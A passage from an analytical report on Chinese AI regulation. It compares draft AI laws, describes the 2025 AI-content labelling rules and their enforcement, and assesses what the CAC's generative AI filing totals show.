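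The drafters corrected this in version 2.0, released on 16 April 2024. The contributors came from 20 academies and universities and one company, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences explained in the collection by Yang, Zhang and colleagues that activities on the list still need a permit in advance. For other activities, only providers with more than a certain number of users have to file, and the authorities supervise them after launch. Smaller providers and organisations that only do research do not have to file.

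Zhou argued that a list would make regulation more predictable. AI changes quickly, and if the law sorts systems into risk grades without clear standards, companies cannot plan and their compliance costs rise. With a published list, a company can look up whether it needs permission. The weakness is that version 1.0 leaves the contents of the list to the AI office, which would also update it periodically. If the office added all large language models, the "negative list" would be a stricter version of the approval that chatbots already need, and companies would have to obtain it before starting research.

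### Registration after designation

The rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), came out on 16 March 2024. Zhang Linghan, one of its drafters, had made the case for development when the Interim Measures appeared. The draft has a category of "critical AI" instead of a negative list. Under Article 50, this category includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models whose computing power, parameter count and user numbers reach "a certain level".

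The regulator decides which systems are critical and notifies the company. Under Article 53, the provider then has seven working days to register on a national platform, and the authorities have 30 working days to record the entry or ask for more material. The company must also appoint a person responsible for safety and assess the risks at least once a year. Developers and providers of other AI assess the risks before offering a product and keep the report for at least three years, but Article 42 does not require them to submit it.

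Article 49 requires a licence only where "laws and administrative regulations" require one. The CAC's filing rules are neither, so under this draft the CAC could not have based a licensing system on them alone. Ordinary filing might have continued alongside the new system, since Article 53 preserves any other registration that "laws and regulations" require, but only if that phrase covers departmental rules such as the CAC's.

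Under Model Law 2.0, the Hangzhou developer from the earlier example would need a permit for its chatbot if chatbots are on the list. If they are not, the developer would launch first and file once it had enough users, while the Chengdu travel agency that calls the chatbot through an API would probably have too few to file at all. Under the rival draft, both companies could launch after assessing their own risks, assuming the CAC's own filings ended. The developer might later receive a notice that its model is critical, but the agency almost certainly would not.

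Wang and colleagues contrast the Model Law's centralised, precautionary approach with the rival draft's flexible tiers, which they consider friendlier to innovation. Several of their names also appear on a later version of the Model Law, so they were not neutral, but this makes their favourable account of the rival draft more credible.

Supporters of the rival draft wanted to ease the burden on ordinary developers. Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology who helped write the draft, argued that uniform regulation could slow China's efforts to catch up. Her academy's research found that small companies generally knew little about the existing rules, so equal treatment could favor large ones. She proposed simpler filing with fewer items for small firms. Companies had also told the researchers that they struggled to separate model testing from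 the required ethics review, and Cheng wanted a single assessment procedure.

The strongest objection to designation is that a harmful service could reach millions of people before officials identified it as critical. Officials would also have to find it without the records that general filing provides. Zhou's complaint about unclear risk grades applies here too, because developers cannot know whether they have reached "a certain level" of computing power until the regulator publishes a number. Zhang answered that the authorities should revise the grades as the technology changes, which is sensible but makes planning harder.

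The CAC probably had a more basic problem with the drafts. Both keep the ban on illegal content, but the rival draft has no general requirement for officials to test a chatbot's political answers before the public can use it. Under the Model Law, such testing would depend on the negative list and on whatever security assessments other rules still required. The current procedure gives the CAC that check on nearly every public chatbot, and the regulator seems unlikely to give it up willingly.

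### What came instead

The NPCSC's 2025 plan also scheduled a first review of changes to the Cybersecurity Law. The committee passed them in October 2025, including a new Article 20 on AI. The article requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. It creates no detailed duties for companies, but it gives later AI rules a basis in national law. Wang had recommended amending an existing law as one possible route, though this amendment left open the choice between licensing, designation and filing.

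The campaign for a full statute continued in 2025. In June the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group released version 3.0 of its draft. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps the negative list and adds a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. Delegates to the National People's Congress also proposed an AI Law again that year, but Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of it in the committee reports on the year's proposals.

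The legislature's plan for 2026 again included AI legislation. That year, officials promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, repeated the promise on 3 November.

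## Content labels, DeepSeek and the turn towards growth in 2025

While the AI Law stalled, the CAC kept writing narrower rules. On 14 March 2025 it released the Labelling Measures with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). Less than two months earlier, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released R1, a model about as capable as the best American ones. Its release raised the question of whether China would now put growth ahead of control. The Labelling Measures are relevant to both aims, since they add duties for companies but also specify fairly exactly how to comply.

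### Visible and hidden labels

The 2022 deep synthesis rules already required labels but gave little detail about their form. The Labelling Measures, in force since 1 September 2025, set out two kinds. A visible label shows people that AI made the content. A hidden label in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored inside the file) records where the content came from.

If someone uses an app to generate a video of a newsreader, Article 4, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), requires the app to put a conspicuous notice on the opening frame or around the player. A binding national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), requires a notice in the video to contain the Chinese for "AI" and for "generated" or "synthesised",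 sit at an edge or corner, and stay up for at least two seconds. Its characters must be at least 5 per cent as tall as the frame's shortest side, which is 54 pixels in a video of 1,080 by 1,920.

Audio needs a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". A chatbot can keep a notice on the screen near its answers. If an app lets users download what they have made, the file must include the visible label too.

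Article 4 covers only services that could confuse or mislead the public. This limit probably excludes few services, because the standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, face swaps, music generators and tools that turn text into pictures or video. The hidden label has no such limit. It is a short string that records whether the content is AI-generated, which company generated it and a unique number for the item. It also has fields for the platform that distributes the content, and spare fields where companies can store a digital signature to protect the label from tampering.

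Metadata is easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without it. A digital watermark, which alters the image or sound itself, can survive some of this copying. Article 5 encourages watermarks, but neither the Measures nor the standard requires them.

Users can also ask for a copy without the visible label. Under Article 9, the provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep logs for at least six months. The Chinese text, in a copy from Zhejiang A&F University, also requires the logs to record who received the content, but the English translation omits this. The exception does not cover the hidden label, so the authorities could still trace the file to the company that made it and then, through the logs, to the user.

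Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* argues that compliance staff may find the standard more useful than the Measures, and that regulators issued the two together because vague rules had frustrated companies. After the Interim Measures of 2023, by contrast, companies waited about seven months for TC260's final testing requirements.

### Platforms, app stores and users

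When the newsreader video reaches a social media platform, Article 6 requires the platform to check and grade the file. The standard gives each grade a code, which goes into the metadata.

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
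| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

The platform also adds its own name and a content number to the metadata, so the next platform can see where the file has been.

The third grade is the hardest to apply. The Measures do not define a "trace", specify how certain a platform must be, or give users a way to appeal. A platform worried about penalties would probably label too much. If it marked a photographer's real picture as suspected AI, the photographer would have to rely on the platform's ordinary complaints process.

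App stores must ask developers whether their apps provide generative AI and, if so, check their labelling materials. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Article 10 keeps the 2022 ban on removing or hiding labels and forbids anyone to forge them maliciously or supply tools for tampering. The Measures contain no penalties and refer violations to existing laws and rules.

Zhang Linghan, who had argued for development in 2023, supported the Measures. In Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, she said they were meant to limit false and harmful information without affecting the user experience, and to make content easier to trace. Her support suggests that some advocates of growth did not see labels as an obstacle.

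### How labelling connects to filing

Article 12 requires providers to submit materials on labelling when they go through "procedures such as for filing algorithms or for safety assessments". The words "such as" mean the requirement could also cover generative AI filing. The CAC can therefore look at a company's labels before it issues a filing number. The article does not specify which materials are required or list poor labelling as a ground for refusal, so it is unclear how much weight the CAC gives the materials.

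The same article requires providers to share label information and help the authorities fight related crimes. Investigators can therefore also use the hidden label, which gives them help that visible notices alone would not.

Other rules soon combined filing with labelling. In April 2025 the CAC and the national weather agency issued measures that require algorithm filing, security assessments and labels for AI weather services, according to Bird & Bird. In September TC260 told government bodies to choose models that had already completed filing, label their output and keep logs for at least a year. This gives companies that want to sell chatbots to government bodies a commercial reason to file.

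### The first penalties

The CAC's earliest known action under the new rules came on 25 November 2025, less than three months after they took effect. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported that the regulator summoned the operators of what it called "a batch of" mobile apps, set deadlines for corrections, and had apps removed from stores or shut down.

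Bird & Bird list violations by generators that left out visible labels, omitted them from exported files or failed to write the metadata. They also list violations by platforms that did not check for hidden labels, warn viewers or give users a way to declare AI content. Most are basic failures that an inspector could find by downloading and opening a file. They give little indication of how the CAC would treat a platform that tried to detect unlabelled content and guessed wrong.

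Enforcement continued in February 2026, when the authorities announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In April the CAC named three apps, including the video editor CapCut, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

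China Daily (2026) put the number of AI-generated audio and video clips made in China in 2025 at more than 2 billion, 14 times the 2024 figure. Even if every item removed in the February campaign had been one of those clips, the campaign would have removed less than 0.03 per cent of them. No published figure shows how many clips lack labels, so it is hard to judge compliance from the penalties.

### Did growth come first after DeepSeek?

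In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, the founder of Ant Group. Regulators had halted Ant's share offering in 2020. In a July 2025 history for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan interpret the invitations to AI founders as a sign of the leadership's new confidence.

Local governments and state-owned companies then rushed to use DeepSeek's models. Doctors used the models to help plan treatment, and officials used them to help search for missing people. Liaoning Province set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

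Some of this enthusiasm was political, because provincial officials wanted to attract investment and look competent. Private investors were less keen, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

In August, the State Council set out the government's growth policy in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as the AI Plus plan. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and aims for an adoption rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030.

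Those targets apply to "new generation" smart devices and AI agents, not to the share of people or companies that use AI, and the plan does not specify what they are percentages of. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so China could move much closer to 70 per cent simply because people replace their old phones.

The plan also keeps the filing system. It directs officials to "optimize" security assessment and filing, which could mean faster reviews, better tests or both, and it promises more tolerance for trial and error in AI applications. Neither provision removes any of companies' existing duties.

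Other events of 2025 point towards state control. In April Xi warned a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The CAC also led a plan for digital identity documents that would give companies less user data and the government more.

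The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff and investors look like a response to its success, but they protect a valuable company from foreign rivals and do not limit what its chatbot can say to users. A government that wanted faster growth could also impose them.

The labels are weaker evidence of a reaction to DeepSeek, because the agencies had published the draft in September 2024, four months before R1. The turn towards growth is also weak evidence, since leaders had already announced the AI Plus initiative at their annual economic conference in 2024. The AI Law's absence from the State Council's 2025 list of bills is no better, since the push to delay the law also came before R1. The main rules and plans were already under way, and DeepSeek's clearest effects were on how quickly public bodies adopted AI and how closely the state watched one company.

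AI companions show how the two aims coexisted. The AI Plus plan encourages companionship apps and praises AI's potential for emotional comfort. Four months later, in December 2025, the CAC proposed rules for human-like AI services. These would require services to remind users after two hours of continuous use and to get a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. By autumn 2026, the CAC's filing notice counted human-like services separately and included one among the new filings for September and October.

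### Singer and Sheehan's policy cycles

Singer and Sheehan attribute these shifts to how technologically strong China's leaders feel and how well the economy is doing. Leaders have room to tighten control when they feel strong and the economy is growing, and they loosen it when China seems behind and growth is weak.

They divide the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 the government spent heavily on AI and regulated it lightly, because it thought China still had to catch up. From 2020 to late 2022 Chinese companies led in facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, and the state cracked down on technology companies. In the third period, ChatGPT appeared while growth was only 3.1 per cent, and the CAC softened its generative AI rules. The fourth period began with DeepSeek.

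The account is harder to apply to 2025 because its two factors conflicted. Chinese models were among the best in the world, which should have led to tighter control, but the economy was weak, which should have led to looser control. Singer and Sheehan acknowledged this conflict and called the period a "crossroads" because of it. They saw early signs of tightening but left open how far it would go.

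The earlier periods fit the account less well than it suggests. In the first, regulation stayed light even though growth was steady at about 6.5 per cent. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 per cent, although it continued through the strong recovery of 2021. In both cases policy followed technological confidence more closely than growth. But if policy always followed confidence, there should have been a broad crackdown in 2025, and there was not.

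A second difficulty is that the account treats control as one thing that rises or falls. In the same months of 2025, the government tightened labelling and its hold on DeepSeek, kept the filing tests, and pushed AI into hospitals and offices. These policies need not conflict. TC260 told public bodies to use filed models, and officials may be more willing to spread AI quickly if the CAC has already checked the models.

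Singer and Sheehan offer another reason for the mild easing after 2023. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, while a post on social media can reach millions. An occasional forbidden answer about Taiwan therefore does little damage to the party's control of information. This argument doesn't depend on the economy, and it may also explain why the CAC would care about labels, which matter most once someone posts the output publicly.

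### What the filing totals count

Singer and Sheehan also cite the growing number of filings as a sign that the CAC is confident it can control what models say. They describe the figures as algorithm registry approvals, but the figures are for generative AI filing.

The totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) reported the figures for 2023 and 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) gave the local registrations for 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covered 2025, and the CAC's notice of November 2026 extends the count to October.

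| Period | New generative AI filings | Total filed | New local registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | – | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

The average pace rose from about 20 filings a month in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and 50 in 2026. The increase did not come immediately after R1. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports a total of 346 at the end of March 2025, so only 44 services completed filing in the first quarter, or about 15 a month. Another 93 did so in the next quarter. Since a review can take up to five months, the later rise could reflect a rush of applications after R1, but it could equally be a continuation of the growth in 2024.

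Local registrations have grown faster than national filings. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, compared with 133 filings at the national level. More companies now seem to be building on existing models than filing new ones.

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative AI tools in April 2025, when the CAC's total for generative AI filings was about 350. The larger figure combines 505 generative AI records with 3,234 records from the registry for deep synthesis algorithms, which involves no national test of a model's answers.

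Even the figure of 505 combines two procedures, national filing and local registration. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) reported 233 local registrations by the end of June, 74 of them since April, which leaves 159 at the end of March. Adding the 346 national filings gives 505.

Trivium's figure is useful instead for estimating how many generative tools of any kind companies have declared. It includes product picture generators and customer service bots as well as large models, and a chatbot that needs both procedures can appear twice. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records and DeepSeek had three, so the number of records is a poor guide to who builds the best models. Trivium estimated that the 3,739 entries came from about 2,000 companies.

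### What rising totals can show

The CAC publishes completed filings, but not applications, refusals or waiting times, so its totals don't show how hard the review is to pass. A total of 446 for 2025 would suggest an easy review if 500 companies had applied, but a hard one if 2,000 had.

A rise could therefore have several causes. More companies may have applied, perhaps to collect cash rewards from cities or to sell to public bodies. Reviewers may have worked faster, or companies may have learned how to prepare. The tests may also have become easier, and only that would indicate looser control.

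Lawyers who handle applications know details that the totals don't include. Cai Peng, a partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, took the longer lists of approved algorithms in 2024 as a sign of a smoother process, according to Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China*. Cai described about two months of submitting documents and revising them at the CAC's request. His account is informed, but it concerns only the algorithm lists. It also suggests that counting formal refusals might not help much, because a company with a weak application may keep revising it or give up.

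Each new total equals the previous one plus the new filings, so the CAC does not appear to subtract services that have closed. The total of 1,245 filings completed since 2023 therefore probably overstates how many services are still running.

Officials present the number of filings as a measure of industrial success. In December 2025 the CAC listed "over 700" filed products among China's technological achievements of the past five years, as reported in Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) advertised the city's 30 per cent share. This gives the CAC an incentive to complete more filings, though nothing published shows that it has lowered its standards to do so.

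Hundreds of services now pass the pre-launch tests each year, so testing has not left China with only a handful of chatbots, as one strong criticism of the system predicted. Nobody outside the CAC knows how many other services the tests delayed, changed or kept off the market.
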